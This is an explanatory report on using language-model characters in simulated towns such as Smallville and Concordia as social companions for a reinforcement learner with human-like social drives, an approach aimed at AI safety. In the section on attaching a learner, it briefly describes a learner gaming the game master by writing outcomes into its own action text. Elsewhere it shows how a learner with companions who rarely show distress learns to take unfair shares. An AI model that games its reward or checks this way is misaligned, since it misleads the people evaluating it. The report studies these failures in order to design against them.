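# Language-model characters as social partners for learning agents

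## Why a learning agent might be given simulated people for company

A language-model character is a simulated person whose words and actions a language model generates from a programmer's description of their name, history, habits and goals. Several characters can live together in one simulated town, where they talk, remember and make plans. People have built them for games, social science and chatbot testing. They might also serve as company for an artificial agent that is learning to live with others.

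That last use comes from AI safety research aimed at building agents with innate social drives modelled on human ones. A child born with every normal human instinct still has to grow up among people before those instincts have much effect. An agent with similar drives would presumably need company too, which is expensive if humans provide it.

### Some machine-learning terms

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it guess each next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its guesses. After training, it can continue almost any text, including one side of a conversation in the way a particular person might speak.

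After this stage alone, a model will continue whatever text it is given, whether a quarrel or a recipe. Companies therefore add a stage called assistant training to make the model helpful. They train it on examples of good replies, collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and then train it further to give the kind of answer that rates well. This process produces the familiar chatbots, and a character is very often one of these assistants playing a part.

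In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Each action changes its surroundings, and the result is scored with a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training shifts the policy toward actions that brought more reward. If an agent in a simulated town is rewarded whenever a neighbour smiles at it, its policy will drift toward whatever makes neighbours smile. That could be favours, jokes or flattery, since a smile brings the same reward however the agent gets it. In this report, the *learner* is an agent that trains among characters, which supply the experience it learns from.

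### Two routes to an agent that treats people well

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), not yet built, that would learn by the same principles as the human brain. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* treats the brain as a reinforcement learner. Its reward function, the rule that decides what counts as rewarding, consists of innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem starts out much like an untrained neural network and changes over a lifetime. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. Byrnes traces even compassion and the sense of justice, directly or indirectly, to the hardwired part.

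Future programmers of a brain-like AGI could write anything into its reward function, and the wrong choice would make it callously indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes sees two broad ways to choose. Designers could decide what the agent should want, such as a better solar cell or whatever its user asks for, and build it to want exactly that. He calls the result "controlled AGI". Or they could work out the innate drives behind human kindness, edit them, install them, and let the agent's particular goals grow out of them, which gives "social-instinct AGI". Designers might not know a social-instinct AGI's goals in detail, so their confidence in it would rest on understanding the process that produced those goals, rather than on knowing the goals themselves, as with a controlled AGI.

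Byrnes proposes that appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience would produce an AGI with prosocial goals and values. He admits this formula is somewhat oversimplified. He wants researchers to pursue both this route and controlled AGI for now, since the two can be combined and nobody knows whether either will work. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts because humans are a working example, while nature has no example of a controlled AGI.

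The human example is reassuring only to the extent that the agent resembles a human, though. If the agent were within the human range in every respect, we could predict its behavior by looking at people. But Byrnes expects that neuroscientists will probably recover only some of the relevant circuits, and that the agent will probably not grow up with a human body in a human community. Its builders would then need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which does not yet exist. If the agent grew up among simulated people, the theory would have to account for that difference too.

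Byrnes has since become more specific about which drives he would copy. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) builds on two. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when another person feels good thinking about you. Byrnes traces pride, norm-following and status-seeking to Approval Reward, among other things. He would leave out spite if it can be separated from the other drives.

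### Why a loving home is not enough

Newcomers to this subject often suggest raising the AI in a loving family instead of giving it social instincts. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with affection and firm boundaries from birth, and that the stories often end in gruesome injuries. A loving upbringing is not enough by itself, because its effect depends on the innate makeup of whatever is being raised.

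Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument at length in a 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a television plot he had heard about, in which a starship captain removes the lever that makes an alien ship immaterial and takes it back to his own ship. Parenting is like that lever because its effect depends on machinery inside the child. We forget the machinery because it is the same in nearly every child, whereas we notice parenting because it varies from home to home.

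Yudkowsky adds a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it must also sense the cold and grow the coat in response. Becoming kind in response to kind parents is also a conditional response. He concludes that a programmer who cannot make a machine kind regardless of its upbringing certainly cannot make one that becomes kind after a good upbringing, and that a machine built to maximise paperclips would still do so after being raised in a loving home.

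In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and architecture. He reasons that networks that perform well tend to arrive at the same concepts, and since values are built out of concepts, the pressures that make concepts converge should act on values too. Byrnes replied in the comments with the example of a chess program that is placed in a family home, wanders until it finds a board, and plays against itself for the next ten years. The program has the same house and parents as the children, but its experience is nothing like a childhood. An environment becomes training data only after somebody has specified how events turn into rewards or errors. Human children play together because they have a drive to play.

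Viteri granted that the programmer must build something in, but held that the shaping could be light. Viteri and Byrnes therefore differ over how much to build in, a much narrower dispute than the essay's title suggests. Byrnes's position seems stronger for present purposes, because a learner that does not care what its neighbours feel has no reason to take anything from them except useful predictions.

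None of this makes upbringing unimportant. People who grow up in very different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life, and the children of the Romanian orphanages show what severe deprivation does to a creature with perfectly ordinary instincts. Byrnes adds two reasons peculiar to machines. An AGI may take irreversible actions early in its career, and it can modify itself more easily than a person can, so wants picked up in childhood could become permanent. (A learner that goes on learning in the real world may also outgrow its childhood, which pulls in the opposite direction.)

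In 2017, Jilk and colleagues argued that basic drives toward social interaction may be essential to developing intelligence, as well as a good anchor for human-friendly behaviour. They proposed raising the agent in a human family, but only after its builders had reverse-engineered human social instincts and installed them. This order avoids the detached-lever objection because the agent would already have the instincts that upbringing acts on.

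Only Yudkowsky's worry about the mechanism itself still stands. The human version is sloppy and noisy, and it works as well as it does because of millions of years of testing under particular conditions. It also produces sullen teenagers and lasting hatreds along with kindness. Byrnes thinks the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable, so designers could turn one up and the other down, but he expects side effects and calls the situation a bit of a mess.

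### The price of human company

Byrnes believes that a loving family would probably work as life experience for an agent with the right instincts. He doubts that it is necessary, and he also doubts, based on arithmetic, that it is practical.

A silicon chip switches about every half a nanosecond. Byrnes estimates, with low confidence, that most operations in a neuron are accurate to about five milliseconds, an interval ten million times longer. If engineers were ten thousand times worse than the brain at spreading a computation over many parts working at once, the machine would still think a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, the learner would get through twenty years of experience in a little over a week.

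A human parent would slow the training down, because people talk at human speed. If the upbringing needs 5,000 hours of conversation, those hours alone take thirty weeks around the clock. A two-second pause before the parent answers lasts more than half an hour by the learner's clock. Developers may also need many training runs before one comes out right, and each would need the same hours of conversation. Byrnes worries that a team that insisted on human company would fall far behind teams that had persuaded themselves, rightly or wrongly, that they could do without it. He notes one partial remedy, which is to let ten copies of the agent talk to ten people for an hour and then merge what the copies learned. This shortens the calendar time but takes just as many hours of people's time.

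Byrnes stresses that the true figure could be much lower or higher than a thousandfold. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, thinks large speedups of a single brain-sized mind are less likely, because graphics chips can calculate far faster than they can fetch data from memory. He expects that a cluster of a thousand chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents in parallel at human speed or better, provided they share most of their skills and memories. If one mind were copied into a hundred separate worlds and the copies pooled their experience, it would then learn nearly a hundred times faster than a person.

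If Cannell is right, twenty years of experience take about ten weeks, and the developers have to find a hundred families. Using human families as company for the agent looks impractical either way.

Byrnes tentatively suggests video. He puts unusual weight on learning by watching people rather than interacting with them, and suspects that interaction could be a small final part of an education made up mostly of observation. Part of his evidence comes from David Lancy's *Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that most cultures rarely pass on skills through deliberate teaching. Byrnes thinks educated Westerners overrate such teaching. Watching in his sense is active, since an onlooker chooses what to attend to, tries to predict what will happen next, and can later practice alone what they saw.

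Developers can speed up a video, which removes the bottleneck, and they can also label it. People tend to imitate those they admire. Parents have little say in whom their children admire, but programmers might be able to mark which people on the screen deserve admiration and adjust the learner's feelings to match. Byrnes says he does not know whether any of this would work.

Video has the advantage of showing real people, but they never react to the learner. Sympathy could perhaps develop that way. Approval is harder, because Approval Reward responds to what another person feels about the learner, and the people in a recording feel nothing about whoever watches it. This may be less of a problem than it seems, since Byrnes allows that people can be moved by the imagined approval of a cartoon hero. But he also keeps some interaction in the plan, and somebody has to supply it.

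Language-model characters could also address the same cost problem. They respond to what the learner does and run at any hour, in as many copies as the developers can pay for. The learner can interact with them and watch them interact with each other. They might not fully keep up with a fast learner. Cannell estimates human experience at roughly 300 tokens a minute, so a learner running at a thousand times human speed would need 5,000 tokens a second from a character talking to it, which is demanding for a large model. A character producing a tenth of that would still be a hundred times as fast as a parent.

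### Earlier plans for a simulated childhood

The idea of raising an AI in a virtual world predates language-model characters. In *AGI Preschool*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) described a class of environments, loosely modelled on preschools, for teaching and evaluating early human-like AGI systems, and discussed how to set up these environments in online virtual worlds.

Cannell's plan is much more ambitious, and its main purpose is testing. Agents would be born, grow up, cooperate and compete inside a sealed simulation, a "simbox", while human judges outside scored how altruistic they became. Each agent would begin by pursuing its own power to affect the world, learn to model the minds around it, and gradually come to care about what they want. Cannell thinks that an agent raised in a suitable society learns other people's values more or less automatically, because it has to predict what those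 people will do. Connecting that knowledge to the agent's own motives is the hard part, and Cannell, like Byrnes, looks to evolution for a mechanism.

In Cannell's account, the simplest useful simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Agents type commands, including things to say, and the model returns what each of them observes. Cannell also expects the technology to fill whole worlds with realistic non-player characters, which the simulation generates purely as predictions of what such people would do. The agents under test, by contrast, are designed to steer events. This comes close to the division between characters and learner. Cannell also requires that the agents not suspect they live in a simulation, so their worlds contain magic in place of technology and no notion of a computer. This requirement would be awkward to meet, because a character that runs on a model trained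 on the internet could easily reveal something that makes the agents suspicious.

Cannell's account of instincts also gives a reason to choose a learning agent's company carefully. Cannell suggests that evolution equips a brain with crude innate detectors that are matched to the right learned concepts during a critical window, and that the match fails when early life differs too much from the conditions in which the detectors evolved. The standard example is imprinting, in which a gosling that sees a person during that window follows the person instead of its mother.

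The characters may not be enough like people for instincts copied from people to respond to the right things in them. They might not differ from one another as people do, so the learner could meet many characters with the same temperament. A character might also change too much from one week to the next for it to make sense to trust it or hold something against it. Finally, the characters may be too agreeable. If the learner finds approval rewarding and its neighbours approve of everything, it gets rewarded whatever it does.

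## How language-model characters are built in Smallville and Concordia

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. To make it play a person, every request must therefore include a text, called the *prompt*, that describes who the person is, what has happened to them and what is going on around them. The part that describes the person is called the *persona*. The model continues the prompt with something the person might plausibly say or do. A program then records what happened and uses the record in later prompts.

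A character is a language model plus a growing file of notes. The characters in a town usually run on the same model, so the differences between them have to come from their files. In 2023, a busy character's notes quickly became too long for a model to process at once, and irrelevant notes worsen a model's output even when they fit. Much of the engineering therefore goes into choosing which notes to include in the prompt.

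### Smallville's memory

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with a cafe, a bar, a park and a college. Its 25 residents all run on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model that has since been superseded. Each resident starts from a one-paragraph persona. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, likes helping people, lives with his wife and son, and enjoys talking about local politics with a colleague. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories.

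From then on, whatever John perceives goes into a list called the memory stream. Each entry holds a sentence in plain English, the time of its creation and the time the program last retrieved it. Most entries are dull (a refrigerator is empty, a student is drinking coffee). When John has to act, the program gives every entry a score with three parts:

- Recency shrinks by one percent for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in about three days. Retrieval resets the clock, and a memory that keeps coming up stays fresh.
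- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the entry is created. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie near each other when texts have similar meanings, and compares them.

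The program rescales each part so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The entries with the highest scores go into the prompt.

In an invented example, Ruth runs a bakery, and Dan comes in and asks to borrow 50 dollars. Ruth has only three memories. She wiped the counter an hour ago. Her oven broke down, a memory the program last retrieved 24 hours ago. Dan repaid an earlier loan, a memory the program last retrieved 72 hours ago. The table gives each raw value and then the rescaled one. The importance and relevance figures are made up.

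| Ruth's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wiped the counter | 0.990 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Dan repaid an earlier loan | 0.485 → 0.00 | 6 → 0.83 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.83 |
| The oven broke down | 0.786 → 0.60 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 2.10 |

The oven's raw recency is 0.99 to the power of 24, or 0.786. Rescaling gives (0.786 − 0.485) / (0.990 − 0.485), or about 0.60. If the prompt has room for two memories, Ruth will answer using the memories of the oven and the repaid loan, but not the counter. The ranking is rather sensitive to the model's ratings. If the model had rated the oven a 3, the repaid loan would have ranked first, with a score of 2.00 against 1.50.

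This sum determines whether Ruth holds a grudge against a learner or remembers its favour. Park and colleagues list failure to retrieve the relevant memory among the most common errors in Smallville, so a learner might wrong Ruth and face no consequences because the search missed that memory.

### Reflecting, planning and talking

A character that draws only on its observations can misjudge its relationships. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a simulated student, which of his acquaintances he would spend an hour with. Using only observations, he chose the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, although they met only in passing. With a mechanism called reflection, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

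Reflection happens whenever the importance of recent events adds up to a set threshold, which is two or three times a game day. The program sends the model the 100 latest entries and asks for the three most salient questions those entries could answer. It searches the memory stream with each question, then asks the model for five insights and the numbers of the entries that support them. The insights join the stream as memories, and later reflections can build on them. A learner's reputation would form through reflection, because Ruth may see Dan repay her four times, but the general conclusion that he is reliable has to come from a reflection on those memories.

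Plans keep a character's day coherent. Without a plan, Klaus eats lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. So each morning the program prompts the model for an outline of the day in five to eight parts, splits the parts into hours, and splits the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. It also stores the plan in the memory stream.

At every time step, the program records what the resident can see and asks the model whether the resident should continue with the current plan or react. If the resident reacts, the program rewrites the plan from that moment. If the resident reacts by talking to somebody, the model writes the two speakers' lines in turn, basing each line on what the speaker remembers about the other person and on the conversation so far, until one of them decides to end it.

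All of this is text, but the town is a video game, so the program has to translate between the two. It stores the town as a tree in which the stove belongs to the kitchen and the kitchen to the house, and turns this into sentences such as "there is a stove in the kitchen". To act on a resident's sentence about making espresso, the program prompts the model to choose a building, then a room, then an object. Ordinary game code then walks the figure there, and the model generates the coffee machine's new state. Residents know only the places they have seen, and their knowledge can go out of date.

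These parts were enough for the residents to organize a party after Park and colleagues gave one of them, Isabella, the intention of holding one at the cafe on Valentine's Day. She invited people as she met them, a friend helped her decorate and brought a man the friend had a crush on, and five residents came at the right time. Human judges found the residents' interview answers more believable with reflection and planning than without, though believability is a fairly weak standard for a learning agent's social partners.

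### Concordia's components

Smallville was one particular town, while Concordia is a software library for building many kinds of town. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues released it from Google DeepMind in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). Developers can connect it to any language model that accepts requests from a program, so results from two Concordia towns may reflect very different models.

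To create a Concordia character, the developer supplies an age, a gender, some traits (perhaps "slightly irritable") and facts about the setting. The model uses these to write a backstory, then uses the backstory to write formative memories at different ages. After that, the character has a long-term memory much like that of a Smallville character.

Concordia differs from Smallville in how it uses a character's memory to produce actions. It places a set of *components* between memory and action, each of which keeps a short statement about one aspect of the character or their circumstances. A component may search the memory and have the language model summarise what it finds. It may also be ordinary code, such as a hunger component that tracks how many calories the character has eaten and how recently. The developer chooses the components, so a character in an economic simulation can have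 one for money and another for debts.

One basic set of components comes from the social scientists March and Olsen, who hold that people generally act as though they were answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? Vezhnevets and colleagues suppose that a model trained on a large amount of human writing can answer these questions reasonably well once it is given a character's history. In one of their examples, four friends are snowed in at a pub while two of them argue over a crashed car, and the three questions are the characters' only components.

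Two sampling steps define the character formally. Sampling means that the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the program draws one, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Write $p$ for the language model, $z_t$ for all the components' statements at time $t$, $z^i$ for the statement of component $i$, and $m_t$ for the long-term memory. Each $f$ is a formatting function that arranges its ingredients into a prompt. The character acts by drawing

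$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(z_t))$$

and updates each component by drawing

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(z_t, m_t)).$$

The action $a_t$ depends on memory only through the components. If no component includes Dan's unpaid debt, the debt doesn't affect what Ruth does. Otherwise, the two steps are the same operation, and $a_t$ is an action only because another program treats it as one.

### The game master and a request for a loan

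That other program is the *game master*. The name comes from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player describes the world and decides what comes of the others' attempts. Concordia's game master has its own memory and components, which describe the world instead of a person. It turns an attempted action into an event $e_t$ and then produces an observation $o^i$ for each character $i$ who would have noticed:

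$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(z_t), a_t), \qquad o^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(z_{t+1})).$$

Here $z$ stands for the game master's own components. The game master also keeps the *grounded variables*, quantities such as money, votes or possessions that ordinary code tracks exactly.

Dan's request for a loan goes through all of these steps. In this example, Ruth has 80 dollars, Dan has 12, and Dan moves first. The game master updates its components and sends Dan only what he is allowed to know, which is that he is in the bakery with Ruth and has 12 dollars. He isn't told how much Ruth has. The observation enters Dan's memory, and his components update to state that his van has a flat tyre, that he and Ruth are on good terms, and that a man in his position would ask a friend. The program joins these statements and adds the question of what Dan does next. The model returns a sentence in which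 Dan asks Ruth to lend him 50 dollars until Friday.

So far Dan has only attempted something. The game master passes the attempt to its components, collects their statements, and has the model write the event: Dan asked and Ruth heard him. No money has moved, so the balances don't change. Ruth receives an observation, but a resident across town does not.

Ruth's components use the memories scored above to decide what she does. They conclude that a regular customer wants to borrow money in a week when the oven needs repairing, and that Ruth is generous but careful with the bakery's money. Such a person would lend part of the sum, so Ruth hands Dan 30 dollars and asks for it back by Friday. The money component confirms that she has 30 dollars and changes the balances to 50 and 42. Both characters then observe the result. If Ruth had tried to hand over 100 dollars, the game master would have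 told her that she could not.

Code controls the money, but a language model writes most of the scene, including whether Dan looked embarrassed and whether Ruth sounded reluctant. A developer has to decide in advance which facts code should control.

Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that the characters are not reinforcement learners. Ruth does not compare the consequences of lending and refusing and choose the more rewarding one. She does what the model predicts someone like her would do. Her behaviour changes because her notes change, while the model's internal numbers normally stay fixed. A learner living beside her would change in the opposite way, through training that adjusts its policy. (They also warn that nobody yet agrees on when the results of such simulations carry over to real life.)

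### The 2025 redesign

Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, reorganised the Concordia library along the lines of software for making video games. Everything that acts is now an entity, which is little more than a name and a set of components. Characters, companies, courts and the game master are all entities. A developer can change the rules of the world by swapping the game master's components, just as they would change a character's personality.

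Every entity in Concordia responds to two calls, observe and act. When it acts, any number of context components contribute information, and exactly one acting component turns that information into an action. Developers can replace only the acting component, which makes it easier to test ways of deciding in otherwise identical characters. Ready-made entities called prefabs serve as starting points. The redesign separates the work of engineers, who write components, from that of designers, who combine them, often without writing new code.

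The new version also lets characters act in turn, all at once, or whenever they like, as people do on social media. The 2023 version could process several characters' turns concurrently, which was much faster but often led to inconsistencies.

The redesign doesn't specify a particular model either. It is meant for comparing AI systems, as the Concordia Contest did, and for telling stories and studying society. Vezhnevets and colleagues also propose using records of these simulated lives as a curriculum for training other AI systems. This purpose is closer to the learner's case, though training on such records is more like watching Byrnes's videos than having company.

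### Later and larger towns

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera moved the characters into Minecraft and ran them on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Smallville's residents largely act one step at a time, but a Minecraft character has to talk, walk and dig in real time. Altera's main addition was to let each character do several things at once, using ten modules that run in parallel, some fast and some slow.

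Modules that run side by side can contradict each other. If one character asks another for a pickaxe, the speech module may agree while the action module sends the character off exploring, and the first character then tries to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. Altera addressed this with a central controller that makes the high-level decisions and broadcasts them to the other modules, including speech. Without that consistency, a learning agent whose neighbour promises help and then wanders off would learn that promises don't predict behaviour.

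Altera also tested whether the characters respond to how others feel about them. A chef had limited food and was surrounded by four hungry characters who liked him to varying degrees. He gave more to those he felt valued him most. In villages of 30, characters with identical personalities settled into jobs such as farmer, guard and blacksmith, but kept to them only if they had a module for modelling others. The largest run Altera analysed had 500 characters. Runs with more than a thousand overloaded the Minecraft server, and some characters intermittently stopped responding.

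The Transmitter's *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* argues that a game world gives the characters' words something to refer to, since "pickaxe" now names an object both speakers can use. This seems right as far as it goes, but *Project Sid* lists among its characters' main limitations a lack of vision and of robust innate drives such as survival, curiosity and community. So the characters can provide company for a creature with instincts even though they have none themselves.

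*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is larger in scale and gives its characters more detailed inner states. It simulated more than 10,000 characters in a city with a road map, employers, taxes and banks, and each character had about 500 interactions a day. A character rates its sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise from 0 to 10, keeps a ranked list of needs from food to self-fulfilment, and gives each relationship a strength from 0 to 100. The software works with language models from several companies. The characters socialize mostly through online messages, which is a drawback for raising a learner.

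Other systems are larger still. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes OASIS, which supports up to a million characters. *YuLan-OneSim* handles up to 100,000 and can also retrain its underlying models in response to outside feedback. Populations this large are useful for studying how rumours spread or opinions polarise, but a growing learner probably needs only a few dozen neighbours it can get to know, which is roughly Smallville's size. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation under pressure to survive, still cites Smallville's design as a central example, though it uses a simpler approach itself.

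### Attaching a learner

A learner of the kind Byrnes has in mind would not be a language model with a persona, but it could still take part in Concordia. In the 2023 version, a participant needs only a name, a way to receive observations as text, and a way to return actions as text, so it doesn't have to contain a language model. The learner could also join Smallville the way a human user can, as a newcomer with no history. The residents greet newcomers, remember them and form opinions of them, as they do with anyone else.

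Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, built two similar worlds, one for reinforcement learners and one for Concordia characters, and compared how much each group built and traded under different governments. The results only partly agreed. Because the worlds were separate, no learner met a character. Putting both in one world would take more work on the learner's side, namely an adapter that translates in both directions.

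To pass text to the learner, the adapter could turn each sentence into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that Smallville uses to search memories. In a town with a map, the learner could read positions and objects directly from the game, and only speech would need converting. Concordia may deliver several observations between two actions, or none, so the adapter would have to combine whatever arrived into one input per decision.

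The simplest way to turn a learner's choices into language is a menu. The learner picks "ask for a loan", "Ruth" and "50", and the adapter writes the sentence. Concordia already supports questions that a character answers by choosing from a list or giving a number. Its simulated telephones also translate language into actions. A language model reads a character's free text and selects an app, a function and the details, and ordinary code then carries out the command.

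A menu offers too few options for real conversation, so a learner without language of its own would need a language model to put its intentions into words. That model could easily spoil the lesson by misrepresenting those intentions. If the learner means to brush Ruth off and the model produces something gracious, Ruth will react to the gracious words, and the learner won't find out how she responds to being brushed off.

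The game master decides whether the learner's action succeeds. It rejects a payment the learner cannot afford, but doesn't need to decide whether asking for the loan was kind. A learner that writes its own sentences might discover that describing an outcome helps bring it about, for instance by writing that Ruth has gladly handed over the money. Grounded variables and a fixed menu of actions both limit this.

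A different judge has to decide whether the action was a good one. A developer could compute a reward from a grounded variable, which is precise but would teach the learner to care about money or votes. The developer could instead base the reward on how the characters feel. After the loan, the program might have a language model make up a rating, from 0 to 10, of how Ruth feels about the learner, and use that as the reward. *Project Sid* similarly used a model to score what its characters thought of one another.

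Byrnes's proposal puts the judge inside the learner, so the characters and the game master would only have to supply signs that Ruth is pleased or hurt. But a human instinct presumably responds to faces and tones of voice, while Concordia outputs a sentence stating that Ruth smiled. Either the adapter would have to render the smile, or the designers would have to build an instinct that responds to text.

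### What a simulated childhood might cost

Suppose the learner hears 2,000 utterances a day from its companions for 20 years, or 14.6 million in total (2,000 × 365 × 20). If each utterance takes one call to a language model and each call takes one second, making the calls in sequence would take about 169 days. Simulating the childhood in a week would require running about 24 calls at once.

One call per utterance is optimistic. If each utterance takes six calls (three for component updates and one each for the utterance, the game master's event and an observation), the total is 87.6 million calls, and about 145 would have to run at once. The estimate also leaves out the neighbours' activity when the learner is not around.

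Simulating two game days in Smallville with 25 residents took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. At that rate, 20 game years would cost at least seven million dollars.

Later measurements are more encouraging. In *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) timed the AgentSociety software with 30,000 characters on 24 graphics chips. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model even then and now superseded. The system completed nearly 30,000 calls in 252 seconds, or about 119 a second, with roughly 348 input tokens and 62 output tokens per call. At that rate, 14.6 million calls take about 34 hours and 87.6 million take eight and a half days. The week-long childhood is therefore feasible on quite modest hardware, at least with a small model and short prompts.

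However, each reply is slow to arrive. The chips reach that speed by working on thousands of requests together, and in the same test a single call took about two minutes. Even with only 1,000 characters, a call took Zhang and colleagues 4.6 seconds. A learner that lives through 20 years in a week runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so it would experience that delay as an 80-minute wait for Ruth to answer. The chips would suit Cannell's pooled copies better, because each copy could live at human speed and a 4.6-second pause would only be awkward. But fitting the childhood into a week would then take about a thousand copies, ten times as many as in Cannell's example.

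## How companions shape what an agent learns

Ruth, the baker in the loan example, could affect a learner in three ways. She partly determines what happens next, because when the learner asks for 50 dollars, she may give it 30, refuse or lecture it. She could also supply the reward, if the developers had her rate every conversation and trained the learner on her ratings. Finally, the learner could imitate her. If it sees her lend money and ask for it back by Friday, it may start setting the same deadline.

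Developers can use imitation, feedback and interaction separately or together. People in a video only give the learner something to imitate. A simulated user in chatbot training may both write the next message and score the last one. Even a character that the learner doesn't imitate and that gives no ratings determines part of what happens next while they interact.

In Byrnes's proposal, the reward comes from drives inside the learner. Ruth affects that reward only through her behaviour, so it matters a great deal whether she winces when a person would.

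### A formula that includes the companion

Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for the learner's action and $b$ for the companion's. The learner's policy is $\pi$, and $\mu$ is the companion's own rule for acting. The function $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ gives the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, and $r(s,a,b)$ is the reward that the learner's drives produce. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the learner can expect

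$$J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad b_t\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,b_t).$$

Training pushes $\pi$ toward whatever makes $J$ largest. The learner has no control over $\mu$, but the best $\pi$ depends on it.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, use a version of this in which the companion disappears into the environment. Averaging over what the companion might do gives

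$$T_\mu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b),\qquad r_\mu(s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

To the learner, a companion is then just part of how the world works, like gravity. Swapping Ruth for somebody else changes $T_\mu$ and $r_\mu$, and with them the best policy, although $r$ itself, which contains the drives, stays exactly the same. (For a character with a memory, $s$ has to include its notes, since Ruth will treat a borrower differently once he has cheated her.)

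### When taking more than a fair share pays

Suppose a learner is dividing something with a neighbour. A fair split earns the learner 0 points of reward, and taking more than a fair share earns it 2. The learner also has an innate aversion to others' distress, so it loses 5 points whenever the neighbour shows distress. If the neighbour shows distress with probability $p$, taking more than a fair share is worth $2-5p$ points on average. These numbers are invented.

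Suppose taking is worth 2 to a learner, and its aversion to distress subtracts 5 whenever a companion shows distress. If people show distress 60% of the time, taking is worth 2 − 3 = −1 on average, so the learner shares. If characters show it only 10% of the time, taking is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the learner takes. The aversion is equally strong in both cases, so a developer who inspected the drives of the learner that takes would find nothing wrong.

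The learner's policy switches to sharing once characters show distress 40% of the time. Characters who showed distress 45% of the time would be rather unlike people but would still teach the learner to share. A town can therefore be inaccurate in places, as long as it falls on the correct side of each threshold that changes what the learner does. The developers may not know where those thresholds are.

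The game master can also introduce the error. In Concordia, the learner sees distress only if the game master mentions it. If Ruth is upset 60% of the time and the game master leaves this out in half of those cases, the learner sees distress 30% of the time. Taking is then worth 0.5, so the learner takes from Ruth even though her behaviour is perfectly realistic.

Suppose half the neighbours in a town show distress 60% of the time and the other half 10%. A learner that can't tell them apart sees distress 35% of the time on average, which makes taking worth 0.25, so it takes from everybody. If it could tell them apart, it would share with the half who show distress more often and take only from the rest.

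### Private conventions in a shared kitchen

Much of the experimental work on how partners shape a policy uses a cooking game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, dish up the soup and serve it, and both get 20 points per serving. The reward doesn't depend on who the partner is, so the partner matters only by affecting what happens next in the game.

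Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, with each agent practising with a copy of itself. For other agents, they recorded people playing together, about 16 long games in each of five kitchens, and trained a small network on half of the recordings to imitate the players. They then put this network into the game as part of the environment and trained an agent beside it. They trained a second network on the other half of the recordings and used it as a test partner.

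The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the test partner. Sixty people recruited online then each played with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation human beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

Agents trained through self-play develop conventions that new partners don't know. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and it waited for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents relied on everyone walking the same way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Self-play works much better in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent, than in cooperative games, where a teammate's unexpected move hurts both players.

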